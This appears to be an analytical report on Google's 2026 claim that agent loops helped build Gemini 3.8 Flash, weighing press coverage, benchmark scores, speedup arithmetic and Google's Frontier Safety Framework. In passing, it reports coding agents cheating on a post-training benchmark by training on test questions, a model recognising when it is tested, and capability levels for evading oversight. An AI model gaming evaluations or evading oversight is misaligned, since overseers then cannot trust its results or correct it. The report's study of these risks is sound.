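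Pichai said Google's first priority for its AI chips was developing frontier models, ahead of meeting customers' demand. This makes it less likely that 3.5 Pro lost chips to paying customers. It could still have lost them to Gemini 4, because by late July Google was training that model too and putting much of its computing power and effort into it.

The success of Flash probably made 3.5 Pro harder to release. In Google's own figures from May, 3.5 Flash already beat 3.1 Pro on several coding and agent tests. Micah Hill-Smith, the chief executive of Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that by August the strongest model Google had released was 3.6 Flash. A Pro model costs more to run, so customers have little reason to buy one that is only slightly better. If Google judged each candidate for 3.5 Pro against the latest Flash, as the Wall Street Journal's report suggests, every Flash release raised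 the standard for the next candidate, so a version good enough to release in June might not have been worth releasing by August.

Government review is another possible cause, though the evidence is thin. Google mentioned its talks with the US government in the same statement as its testing of 3.5 Pro, and 凤凰网科技 said the talks covered the model's capabilities and the safety standards the industry should follow. OpenAI had recently delayed GPT-5.6 after government requests, and Anthropic had withdrawn its two most advanced models for part of June after an export control order, according to Reuters. But Bloomberg's sources emphasized coding, and Google didn't claim that the government was delaying the model.

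Google was already using AI heavily for its own programming. According to eWeek, the company said that AI generated 75% of its code and that engineers approved it before use. Pichai told investors that a team working on the Chrome browser expected to finish a two-year reorganization of its code in three months. In a project like that, the team knows what the finished software should do and can check whether it still does it. But nobody at Google could specify in advance which training data would make 3.5 Pro good enough, and the late-June data update was an expensive guess that proved wrong. Writing code faster helps with such research, but evidently not enough to keep 3.5 Pro on schedule.

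### Changes at the top of DeepMind

On 5 August, with 3.5 Pro still unreleased, Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Cai's *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the technology chief who had helped lead the coding effort, took over daily operations as senior vice president. Alphabet's shares fell 4%.

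Four of Google's best-known researchers, Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le, left at the same time and founded Discovery Loop. The company will look for breakthroughs in machine learning, science and engineering. Google is investing in it, and Google's cloud business is providing computing power. Noam Shazeer, who had led Gemini with Dean and Vinyals, had gone to OpenAI in June. That same week, John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, had announced that he was moving to Anthropic.

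The official and unofficial explanations for the leadership changes differ. Hassabis told staff he wanted to concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches human intelligence) because it was close. Pichai wrote that the two of them had long discussed such a role. Alphabet didn't explain why the changes came at the same time. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) presented the changes alongside the late flagship, the loss of researchers and pressure from OpenAI and Anthropic. An engineer at DeepMind told Nolan that Google usually responds to underperformance with a big reorganization, and that the trouble with its models might have sped this one up. Other employees saw power moving from DeepMind's base in London to Google's headquarters in California. Google disputed that, saying DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

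The August changes came after the missed dates in June and July, so they can't have caused them. Shazeer's departure is a more plausible contributor, since it came in the month when Google was supposed to release 3.5 Pro and was instead changing its training data. But neither Bloomberg's sources nor Nolan's blamed it for the delay. The changes removed most of the people who had spoken for Gemini in the spring. Of the four leaders who discussed self-improvement with Logan Kilpatrick in May, only Kavukcuoglu was still at Google when it released Gemini 3.8 Flash.

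## What Google said on 2 September and how Fortune reported it

Tulsee Doshi and Raluca Ada Popa, who signed Google's announcement, made the claim about the agent loops in a single sentence. They wrote that Gemini 3.8 Flash and its cybersecurity version, 3.8 Flash Cyber, shared "the same foundational intelligence" and were "further accelerated by long-running agentic loops" that were "designed to recursively evaluate and refine the underlying models." They didn't use the term recursive self-improvement or write that Google was getting close to it. In its summary line the next day, Fortune reported that Google had said it was getting close to recursive self-improvement.

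### What the sentence claims

"Accelerated" could mean that the loops shortened the time Google needed to develop the models, or that they made the finished models more capable. It can't mean that the new models run faster, because Google wrote in the same announcement that 3.8 Flash has the same speed as 3.7. If agents test a model overnight and engineers read the results in the morning, a company might release much the same model a week earlier. That wouldn't show that each generation is better at producing the next.

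"Recursively" is just as loose, since people also use the word for any process that repeats. Suppose an agent tests a model, finds that it often fails at repairing databases, writes more practice problems of that kind and tests the retrained model. If the same agent does this twenty times, the model may improve each time while the agent stays the same. Google's sentence could describe that process, or one in which the retrained model takes over the agent's job after every round, which is recursive in the sense that RSI requires.

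"Designed to" describes what Google wanted the loops to do, and they may do it well, poorly or not at all. But the phrase applies only to the evaluating and refining. Google stated as fact that the loops had accelerated the models, so it did claim that they had some effect.

In the next sentence, Doshi and Popa credited the "significant coding and reasoning gains" to "a number of innovations," but named only rigorous training in cybersecurity. The loops may be among the unnamed innovations, but if Google had considered them the main cause, this was the obvious place to say so.

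After a list of test results, Google also attributed the gains to "a core design choice," saying that 3.8 Flash "works harder." On complex tasks, the model takes extra reasoning steps and calls its tools repeatedly, sometimes using more tokens. This explanation is about how the finished model handles a customer's task, whereas the loops and the cybersecurity training are about how Google built it.

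These explanations could both be true. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to keep checking its work, and if agents helped choose the problems for that training, the loops would have caused some of the extra diligence. But Google didn't connect the two explanations, so readers can't tell from the announcement whether the loops account for most of the improvement or almost none of it.

### What Google left out

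Google did not name the model that ran the loops. It could have been 3.7 Flash, an unfinished version of 3.8 Flash, or a larger unreleased model, such as a candidate for Gemini 3.5 Pro. If it was 3.7 Flash, it helped build its own successor, which is fairly close to the usual idea of self-improvement. If it was a larger model, the process was more like distillation, and the improvement in Flash would provide little evidence about whether Flash can improve itself.

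Google also did not explain what the loops changed. Agents could have written training examples, chosen problems for reinforcement learning, repaired the programs that grade a model's answers, or tuned the training code. Any of these could count as refining a model. Google DeepMind based 3.8 Flash on 3.7 Flash, so the loops most likely worked on post-training rather than on a new base model.

That would fall well short of the strictest definitions of RSI. Amir Efrati's *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’* cited a researcher who defines RSI as the point where a model could independently redesign its whole architecture and develop an entirely new model. Google DeepMind describes the architecture of 3.8 Flash only by referring readers to the documentation for 3.7 Flash.

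The most important omission is what people do in the loops, because that determines whether the loops belong to degree 2, like AlphaEvolve, or to degree 3, where agents choose and judge the experiments. The term "long-running" doesn't settle this, because a loop can run for weeks while a person approves every change, or make hundreds of changes in an afternoon without anyone reviewing them.

Google also gave no figure for how much the loops helped, although it gave figures elsewhere in the announcement. For example, its Chrome security team found that 3.8 Flash Cyber produced 2.6 times as many correct patches as the best commercial models. Measuring the effect of the loops is harder than counting patches because it would require a control version of the model. Google may have trained one without publishing the result.

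Google disclosed much more about AlphaEvolve in 2025, when its researchers explained which models it used, what those models changed, what people contributed and how much training time it saved. But they were writing a technical paper, while Doshi and Popa were introducing a product. AI companies also have good commercial reasons to keep their training methods secret, so the missing details are not evidence that the loops did little.

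Google DeepMind doesn't mention the loops in the model card, the document that describes the model's limits and safety tests, though it would be a natural place for more detail. The card also omits the cybersecurity training, which Google openly credited with improving the model, and it refers readers to the 3.7 Flash card for training data, hardware and software. The omission of the loops is therefore weak evidence against them.

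In the safety section of the announcement, Google also didn't explain who reviewed the agents' changes during development, or what would have happened if an agent had refined the model in a way that its engineers didn't want. This is the part of RSI that worries safety experts most. The measures Google described concern the finished product. They include safeguards against people who might misuse 3.8 Flash for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google also reported that the Gemini 3.8 models had become better at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads.

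### Shunyu Yao's post

The term RSI came from Shunyu Yao, a Google DeepMind researcher. When Google released 3.8 Flash, Yao wrote on X that the model was "one small step for model, one giant leap for RSI," Shao reported in Fortune. He was adapting Neil Armstrong's words on the Moon.

In the joke, Yao treated the improvement from 3.7 to 3.8 as modest and the way Google achieved it as the important part. That is a sensible way to judge an early version of a new method. If agents had improved a model with very little human help, the result would be notable even if the model got only slightly better, because Google could then repeat the process with a stronger model.

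But Yao's line gives no details that would let anyone check whether this happened, so it is poor evidence of how much progress 3.8 Flash represents toward RSI. He may know a great deal about the loops, or he may have been celebrating a launch with colleagues. Shao presented him as a researcher and didn't suggest he was speaking for the company. The post is still good evidence that at least one person inside DeepMind thought of the model as progress toward RSI, so Fortune didn't invent the connection.

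Another AI researcher is also named Shunyu Yao, and readers could easily mistake the post for the verdict of this pioneer of agent loops. TinyFish, a company that builds AI agents, published a profile of the other Yao, who worked on a method called ReAct in 2022 as a Princeton doctoral student and Google Research intern. In ReAct, a language model reasons, acts, observes the result and reasons again. Modern agent loops follow much the same pattern. On a set of tasks called ALFWorld, agents that reasoned this way succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 45% for agents that only acted.

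### How Fortune described the claim

According to the summary line of Fortune's article, Google says it is "getting close" to RSI. The claim is weaker in the body, where Shao wrote that Google had begun citing the pace of its Flash releases as a sign that it was "at the forefront" of RSI.

Being at the forefront and getting close are different claims, because a company can be ahead of its competitors and still be far from the goal. Google's sentence about loops doesn't establish either claim, since it doesn't compare Google with other laboratories or define what reaching the goal would mean.

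The announcement gives some support to Shao's weaker version. Doshi and Popa opened by noting that this was Google's third Flash release in six weeks, and later wrote that the loops had accelerated the models. Shao connected the two statements, which Google had not explicitly done. This is a natural reading, and Yao's post made it more so.

The summary line is harder to justify. Shao doesn't quote anyone at Google saying that the company is getting close to RSI, and nothing else in the article amounts to such a statement. At many publications an editor writes the summary line. Whoever wrote this one probably condensed the sentence about the forefront, and perhaps Yao's "giant leap," into something Google had not said.

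The body of Shao's article also gives a more modest picture of Google's progress than the summary line does. Shao describes what many laboratories do as "somewhat similar to RSI," usually with a good deal of human oversight and input, and refers to "RSI-like techniques" when discussing what Google might do next.

Two details in the body of the article make Google's position sound firmer than it was. Shao quoted the sentence about the loops without the words "designed to," so it reads as a claim that the loops already "recursively evaluate and refine" the models. Shao also wrote of Google's use of "self-improvement loops," in quotation marks, but that phrase doesn't appear in the September announcement. Google had used it in May for two agents working on a game.

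Other outlets made similar changes. i-SCOOP, a business technology site, also left out "designed to" and wrote that the loops had sharpened the core that both models share. iClarified's *Google Launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* (2026) reported that Google credited the coding and reasoning gains partly to the cybersecurity training and partly to the loops, though Google had named only the training. These changes are small, and "accelerated" already implies that the loops did something useful. But someone who read only the press coverage would think that Google had measured the loops' contribution, or at least vouched for it more firmly than it did.

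Retelling can also make a company sound more cautious. A month earlier, Efrati had reported on the speech by DeepMind's strategy chief, Jasjeet Sekhon, and added his own judgment that the industry was nowhere near a model that could redesign itself. 鲍 covered the same speech for a Chinese financial news site in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注* and presented Efrati's judgment as an admission by Sekhon.

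### Why the claim seemed more direct than earlier ones

Shao called the September sentence a more direct claim about model development than Google had made in its previous Flash announcements, because Google now said the loops had worked on Gemini itself. In May the loops had improved a game, and in August they had helped train a robotics model.

Gemini 3.8 Flash is a coding model that Google sells for running agents, so it could do the loop's work of refining models, which a game or a robotics model could not. If 3.7 Flash helped to refine 3.8 Flash, then 3.8 Flash could take over that job and perhaps do it better. September was the first time in this series that Google described a loop whose product could do the loop's work.

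Shao's comparison holds for the Flash announcements but not for everything Google had published. Google had already reported that AlphaEvolve used Gemini models to help train Gemini models. AlphaEvolve made training more efficient but did not change what the model learned. Google's September claim was more ambitious than its claim about AlphaEvolve, because agents that evaluate and refine a model are working on its abilities, but Google gave far less evidence for it.

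Shao also went slightly further than the announcement by writing that, according to Google, the loops "refined the Gemini models themselves." Google had said that refining the models was the loops' purpose. Shao was still right that something had changed. Google had talked about self-improvement mainly as a plan, and now it briefly mentioned it in describing how it had built a product.

### Google's other statements

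No other official Google statement from early September is known to use the term RSI or to claim that the company was getting close to it. Sundar Pichai posted about the new model on X on 2 September. Plumb (2026) reports in *Google’s Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents* that Pichai wrote that the model delivered "significant leaps" over 3.7 Flash and discussed software engineering, agents and cybersecurity. Plumb's account of the post does not mention how Google had built the model.

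On 3 September, the day of the Fortune article, a podcast featured Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had taken over the daily running of DeepMind in August. Google's notice of the episode, *Be in the know of what's next*, lists frontier models, coding agents and artificial general intelligence as the topics. RSI isn't among them, although it could easily have come up in a conversation about coding agents. The podcast doesn't explain Fortune's wording, because Shao doesn't cite it. Someone else at Google may have used the term in a social media post that attracted no coverage.

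| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Statement | Use of "RSI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 August | Sekhon, at a conference | Current technology doesn't qualify, but RSI will probably arrive within a couple of years | Yes |
| 2 September | Google, in its announcement | Agent loops "further accelerated" the new models | No |
| 2 September | Pichai, on X | 3.8 Flash makes "significant leaps" over 3.7 Flash | None in Plumb's account |
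| 2 September | Yao, on X | "one giant leap for RSI" | Yes, in his own post |
| 3 September | Kavukcuoglu, on a podcast | Frontier models, coding agents and artificial general intelligence | None in Google's notice |
| 29 November | Kavukcuoglu, in an interview | RSI is a major factor in DeepMind's progress | Yes |

Fortune's summary line is closest to the August forecast by Sekhon, a Google executive who expects RSI within a couple of years. "Getting close" is a fair paraphrase of his view, and he also said that "betting against it would appear to be unwise." But he was speaking about the whole industry, a month before Google released 3.8 Flash, and Shao doesn't mention him.

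Google's reticence in September was unusual for the industry. Efrati wrote in early August that researchers had used the term RSI since at least early 2023, but that companies had begun using it in public statements only in recent weeks. On 6 September, four days after Google's announcement, OpenAI published two pieces that discussed RSI, one of them by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog about AI, joked that it was apparently "RSI day" at OpenAI and noted that the other piece didn't spell out the abbreviation. OpenAI also described how its own researchers used coding agents and charted the change in their daily work. Google published nothing comparable about its loops with 3.8 Flash.

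Google may have avoided the term because its loops didn't meet the standard Sekhon had set out in August. It may also have thought a product announcement for developers was the wrong place for a phrase that alarms safety experts. Or the people who wrote the announcement may have cared less about the subject. Doshi and her colleague Logan Kilpatrick had discussed RSI in May on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in an episode called *The Model Eats the Scaffolding*. The host said in his introduction that RSI was definitely part of Google's plan, but that the company didn't seem as singularly focused on it as other AI leaders.

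Kavukcuoglu made the claim explicit almost three months later, in an interview published on 29 November. He described RSI as a major factor behind DeepMind's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability* (Faridi, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that he also credited RSI with the faster pace of releases. Shao had drawn the same connection in September, and so seems to have understood the company's thinking well.

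Kavukcuoglu's claim was still weaker than Fortune's summary line might suggest. The News International described the approach as AI systems that help scientists design, train, debug and improve the next systems. Scientists remain involved under that definition, which fits degree 2 at least as well as degree 3. Google had also released Gemini 4 models by then, and Kavukcuoglu was describing the laboratory's overall progress, so his remarks don't show how much the loops contributed to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

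## What the evidence on Gemini 3.8 Flash supports

Google hasn't described its loops, so outsiders have to work from what such a loop could plausibly do and from tests of the finished model. The tests show that 3.8 Flash is better at coding than 3.7 Flash, but they are much weaker evidence of how Google improved it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that public benchmarks measure what models can do, and that only evidence from inside the companies can reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development.

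### How a loop could refine a model

What follows is a reconstruction based on published research, not a description of Google's system. Suppose engineers want a model that is better at repairing software. They give an agent a copy of the current model, a set of tests and a computing budget. The agent could then work like this:

1. It runs the model on thousands of tasks and sorts the failures. It finds, say, that the model often stops after fixing the first of two bugs.
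2. It writes practice tasks that contain two bugs, each with a program that checks the repair. It throws out tasks that the model always or never solves, because reinforcement learning needs a mixture of successes and failures to learn from.
3. It proposes a change to post-training, such as adding the new tasks or giving no reward for a half-finished repair.
4. It trains a copy of the model briefly with that change.
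5. It tests the copy on tasks that it kept out of training, and on other abilities that the change might have damaged.
6. It keeps the copy if the results are better, records what it learned and starts again.

Researchers have built parts of this process. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model write its own training material from a text, trained the model on it, and rewarded the model for material that led to better answers. Without access to the texts, the model then answered 47% of questions about them correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the texts alone. But it tended to forget earlier material as it learned more, so step 5 has to cover other abilities.

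*PostTrainBench* (2026), by Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, comes closer to testing the whole self-improvement loop. It gave coding agents ten hours on one AI chip to post-train a small base model. The agents improved the models considerably, but the results usually fell well short of the developers' own post-trained versions. Some agents also cheated, for example by training on the test questions.

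Chance alone can make a self-improvement loop appear to work, even if the agent doesn't cheat. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect, and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points. The best of the 100 will typically look about five points better than the original model. If the agent keeps that version and repeats the process, it will report steady progress while the model stays the same. The remedy is to retest the best version on fresh tasks, much as the AlphaEvolve researchers held back half of their matrix shapes.

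A loop can also improve one ability at the expense of another. Google DeepMind reported that 3.8 Flash did 5.4 percentage points worse than 3.7 on an automated test of safety in multiple languages. Reviewers found that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious, and no evidence connects them to the loops. Still, a loop that measured only coding performance would not detect a decline like this.

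This loop is degree 2 if engineers choose the target in step 1 and approve each change in step 3, and degree 3 if the agent does both. The finished model could be identical in either case, so we cannot determine the degree by testing 3.8 Flash.

### DeepSWE scores for four Flash models

DeepSWE provides the best series of coding scores for Flash, as long as all the scores come from the same version of the test. *DeepSWE v1.1* reports that 3.5 Flash's score rose from 28% to 37% when Datacurve moved from version 1 to version 1.1 in June, although the model and the tasks were the same. That rise is larger than the gain from 3.7 to 3.8 Flash. All the scores below are from version 1.1.

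| Model | Score | Gain in points | Reduction in failures | Days since previous release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash | 37% | | | |
| 3.6 Flash | 48.6% | about 12 | 18% | 63 |
| 3.7 Flash | 65.3% | 16.7 | 32% | 23 |
| 3.8 Flash | 73.7% | 8.4 | 24% | 20 |

The gains are large, and outside testing supports the latest score. Google reported 73.7%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google launches two Gemini 3.8 models with cutting-edge reasoning capabilities* (2026). Datacurve measured 73.8% in its own run, according to LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*.

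Small differences in score mean little, however. Google DeepMind's model card gives 3.7 Flash 65.3%, while Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* gives 63.7%, a difference of fewer than two of the test's 113 tasks. By either figure, 3.8 Flash solves roughly ten more tasks than 3.7 Flash. The first step in the table is less certain because Datacurve ran 3.5 Flash at medium effort and 3.8 Flash at high effort.

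On the same test, Shao reported that Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort and Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort each passed about 74% of attempts, with overlapping error ranges. Gemini cost an average of $2.36 per task, a fifth of Opus's $11.84. Gemini used more output tokens and took more steps, but its tokens were much cheaper. When Google's introductory price ends in January, the same work will cost about $4.72 per task, or 40% of the Opus cost.

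Datacurve's tasks are original and graded separately, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training and can't pass by tampering with the tests. This makes these scores hard to dismiss, and if agent loops did contribute to them, they improved the model's real coding ability.

But AI research involves more than coding, and 3.8 Flash improved much less elsewhere. On HLE-Verified, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, Google reported a score of 54.9%, compared with 53.6% for 3.7 Flash. According to Shao, 3.8 Flash ranked only tenth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index the day after its release. One would expect this uneven progress from post-training aimed at coding and agents, with or without loops.

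A more relevant test is MLE-Bench, in which agents build and train machine-learning models. Google DeepMind reported that 3.6 Flash scored 63.9%, up from 49.7% for 3.5 Flash and well above the 42.6% for the larger 3.1 Pro. An agent with that skill could be useful in steps 3 and 4 of the loop. But Google DeepMind didn't include MLE-Bench results in its 3.7 Flash card, so the card doesn't show whether the skill kept improving in the model that may have helped build 3.8.

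### How much of the gain came from extra work

A model can score higher because it is more capable or because it spends longer on each task. Google credited 3.8 Flash's gains partly to the second reason, writing that the model "works harder." Artificial Analysis found that, at high effort, 3.8 Flash used 30% more output tokens per task than 3.7 and took more turns in agent tests. The average cost per task rose from $0.40 to $0.58, and the time rose from 2.2 to 2.5 minutes.

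Comparing effort settings roughly separates the two effects. 3.8 Flash at medium effort scored 57 on the Intelligence Index at $0.41 per task, while 3.7 Flash at high effort scored 56 at $0.40. The new model was therefore one point ahead at about the same cost. The other two points of its three-point gain came with additional spending.

That one point is too small to measure the improvement precisely, since Artificial Analysis rounds its scores. The other two points may still matter, because High was the top effort setting for 3.7 Flash and customers couldn't have gained them by making the old model work longer. Working longer productively also takes skill, since a model that doesn't know when to check a result or try another approach can waste any number of tokens.

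The pattern of gains suggests that Google improved this skill specifically. On a test of customer service for a bank, 3.8 Flash scored 45%, up 12 points. If the test still had the 14% weight that Artificial Analysis published in June, that gain alone would account for 1.7 points of the three-point rise in the index. In such tests, an agent takes many steps and can recover from its mistakes, so persistence helps more than it does on exam questions.

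The previous release followed the same pattern. Axios quoted Google as saying that 3.7 Flash "thinks more diligently" three weeks before Google credited agent loops with accelerating a Flash model. Artificial Analysis found that 3.7 Flash cost 30% less per task than 3.6, but Google had halved the price of tokens. If Artificial Analysis used the original price for 3.6 Flash, the same token use would have cost 50% less, so 3.7's billed token use per task was about 40% higher. Google was therefore already taking Flash in this direction, and "works harder" isn't evidence of the loops in particular.

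Over the whole series, though, extra work can't explain the improvement. In June, 3.5 Flash cost an average of $7.34 per DeepSWE task. 3.8 Flash cost $2.36, which would be between $4.72 and $5.66 at 3.5 Flash's token prices, depending on the split between input and output. So 3.8 Flash solved about twice as many tasks at a lower cost per task, even at the old prices. Google clearly learned how to make a much better small model between May and September, but it's unclear how much AI contributed to that.

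For self-improvement, the computing power a model needs matters as well as its score. A laboratory that runs thousands of agents runs them on chips it could otherwise use for training. If each new model solves slightly more problems but needs 40% more computing power per problem, the laboratory may have to run fewer agents. Google advised customers who care most about efficiency to lower the effort setting or stay with 3.7 Flash, and its own research teams face the same choice.

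### Why frequent releases are weak evidence

A company can release a year of improvements as one version or as ten, and the model will be equally good at the end of the year. The pace of releases therefore shows how fast a model is improving only when combined with the size of each improvement.

On that measure, Flash didn't improve faster with 3.8. The index score rose four points in the 23 days before 3.7 Flash and three points in the 20 days before 3.8, slightly less per day. The largest reduction in DeepSWE failures also came with 3.7 Flash. This doesn't prove the loops were useless. The remaining tasks are probably harder, Google may have used loops for 3.7 without saying so, and progress might have been slower without them.

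Parallel work can also shorten the interval between releases without making anyone faster. Suppose four teams each need 12 weeks to develop an improvement, and they start three weeks apart. If each team adds its finished change to the latest version of the model, the company can release a new version every three weeks. Google had several teams working on Flash in parallel, so this could easily explain part of the faster pace.

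Google's shift of people and chips to coding could also have sped up the releases without loops. In November, Artificial Analysis described Gemini 4 Neon as a further acceleration of Google's releases but only a small gain in intelligence.

### Anthropic's measure of AI-led research

Anthropic has published the kind of figure that Google left out. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

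The estimate has serious limits. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a high number, and it used ratings from its own models, which may rate work by other copies of Claude too generously. The share also depends on what counts as leading a piece of work, and people still supervised all the work. If Claude led many routine tasks while people led the few that produced most of the progress, Claude's 26% of the work could account for much less than 26% of the results.

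Even so, the figure is more useful than a claim that loops accelerated a model. It covers a particular month and a defined body of work, and Anthropic can repeat the measurement to see whether the share is still rising. If Google published the same share for Gemini, readers could roughly tell whether its agents were assisting with projects or had begun to run them.

Anthropic has also tested research judgment, which separates degree 3 from degree 2. At difficult points in real research sessions, it compared Claude's proposed next step with the one a human researcher had chosen. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This test covers only part of research judgment, because choosing one good step is easier than choosing a good project and following it for months.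 But it is more direct evidence than DeepSWE, where somebody has already decided what each task should achieve.

### What a share of the work does to the speed of the whole

Suppose that AI agents do 26% of a laboratory's work and do it ten times as fast as people. This is an illustration, because Anthropic's 26% is a share of the work that Claude led, not a share of the time saved. Out of every 100 days of work, 74 stay as they were and 26 shrink to 2.6. The whole job takes 76.6 days, so the laboratory works

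1 / (0.74 + 0.026) ≈ 1.3 times as fast.

Making the agents faster would barely help. Even if they finished their share instantly, the job would still take 74 days, a speedup of only 1.35 times. This is Amdahl's law, under which the part of a process that doesn't get faster limits the speed of the whole. Giving the agents more of the work would help far more. If they did 90% of it at the same tenfold speedup, the laboratory would work 5.3 times as fast.

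The calculation is too simple in two ways. People have to check what the agents produce, so the human share may grow as the agents get faster. The Decoder reported that human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Cheap agents can also run experiments that nobody would have had time for, and those may improve the final model without shortening the schedule.

Anthropic's experience suggests that modest speedups are realistic. Claude wrote a large majority of the code that went into the company's products, according to its August 2026 Risk Report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but didn't yet believe AI had doubled its speed. If AI can write most of a laboratory's code without doubling the speed of its research, Google's loops could have been a real help with 3.8 Flash and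 still have saved only a few days.

### Whether each improvement speeds up the next

In an intelligence explosion, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, so a single speedup, even a large one, doesn't qualify. To work out whether this would happen, economists who study research use *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when the total amount of research behind it doubles.

Suppose that AI does all the research and that software twice as good does research twice as fast. To double the quality again, the laboratory needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as it needed for the last doubling, but it gets through that research at twice the speed. Each doubling therefore takes

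2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before.

If *r* is 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before and 0.71 times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. If this went on without limit, all the doublings, including the first, would fit into about three and a half years. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research and twice as long, so the doublings take one, two, four and eight years. AI does all the research in both cases, but progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

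Research can get much harder without pushing *r* below 1. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. But density had doubled about 21 times in that period, while the number of researchers had doubled only about four times, which gives an *r* of about 5 for chips.

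Estimates for AI software are lower and much less certain. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) used a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling would take 0.89 times as long as the last, so progress would accelerate slowly. At 0.4, each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last, and at 3.6 it would take 0.61 times as long. The best available estimate thus favors acceleration, but the range extends well into deceleration.

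The Flash releases can't narrow this range. Calculating *r* requires knowing how much research went into each version, and Google hasn't published that. Benchmark scores don't measure doublings of quality either, since a rise from 37% to 74% doesn't mean a model is twice as good at research. The formula also assumes that AI does all the research and that a shortage of chips doesn't hold it back, neither of which was true at Google in September.

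### What Google's safety assessment adds

Google did publish one judgment about whether its Flash models can do AI research, but for safety reasons and in a different document. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company checks its models against critical capability levels, at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It added lower tracked capability levels in April for harm that is significant but not severe. Two critical levels concern AI research:

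- **Acceleration:** people have used the model to speed up AI development, and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate.
- **Automation:** the model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

A related tracked level covers stealth (a model's ability to get around oversight) and situational awareness (its ability to understand the setting it is working in).

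Google DeepMind tested 3.7 Flash in August and found that it reached none of these critical levels, or even the alert threshold that Google sets below each one as a warning. The model could complete individual coding tasks but couldn't chain them into a full research workflow without human intervention. It could recognize when it was being tested, but it couldn't get around the test's restrictions.

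This result is compatible with useful agent loops. In the reconstruction above, engineers could fix the order of the six steps in advance and have the model carry out one at a time. The surrounding software would chain the steps together, which the model can't do. Google DeepMind expects any acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone." But the result counts against the idea that 3.7 Flash ran a research program by itself, and so against degree 4 and the more ambitious forms of degree 3.

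Google DeepMind judged 3.8 Flash from the results for 3.7. The framework requires a full assessment before the first release of a new frontier model. A later version needs one only if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and Google believes the increase could undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. Google DeepMind found no such increase in the areas the framework covers, and concluded that 3.8 Flash was also unlikely to reach any tracked or critical level.

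On the same day, Google advertised "significant improvements" in software engineering. The two statements are compatible, because a model can get better at programming without getting materially better at research. But programming is a large part of AI research, which the framework covers. Google DeepMind evidently decided that solving about ten more DeepSWE tasks didn't matter much for research. That is reasonable, although the card contains no new research test to support it.

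3.7 Flash would have met the definition of the acceleration level if it had run the loops and they had made AI progress substantially faster than before. In September, Google credited the loops with accelerating the new models, but its safety assessment implies that any acceleration was not substantial by historical standards. Together, the announcement and the assessment suggest that the loops helped Google a little, or in a narrow area.

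That inference fails if another model ran the loops. The two cards cover models that Google sells, so they don't show what an unreleased candidate for Gemini 3.5 Pro or an early version of Gemini 4 could do. The framework requires Google to review risky internal uses of a model that has reached one of these levels. But the full assessment comes before a new model's first release outside the company, so a stronger model could work on Gemini for some time before the public saw any result.

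Readers also have to trust Google's judgment of its own models. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organization GovAI, welcomed the new tracked levels but criticized the limited external accountability. Google says it will involve outside experts "as needed," but it doesn't say when that would be, what information they would receive, or who can block a release.

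For the two research levels, Google may use both tests of the models and information about how much AI has sped up its own work. It reasons that no outsider is likely to put significantly more effort into AI research than Google does, so its own experience is a good guide to what the models can do. The effect of the agent loops on Gemini 3.8 Flash is this kind of information, so Google has a safety reason to measure it even if it never puts the number in a product announcement.

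## How commentators read the claim beside the missing flagship

Most coverage of Gemini 3.8 Flash was about the missing flagship, the low price or the test scores. Few writers are known to have discussed whether AI had helped to build the model. Comments on the delay aren't evidence of a view on that question, because someone can think Google had fallen behind without having any opinion about its agent loops.

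### The few who discussed self-improvement

Shunyu Yao's post about a "giant leap for RSI" reached more readers than Google's own sentence about loops. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) picked it up within hours. Its *谷歌邪修Gemini 3.8 Flash！险胜DeepSeek，姚顺宇：RSI一大步* (2026) noted that Google had released three Flash models in six weeks while losing senior people such as Jeff Dean. It suggested that Yao's post might explain how, and that the three models might be only the beginning.

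This is a reasonable guess, but the departures do little to support it. Google released 3.6 Flash on 21 July, two weeks before Dean left, and work on 3.7 had probably begun by then. Most of the engineers who train the models also stayed.

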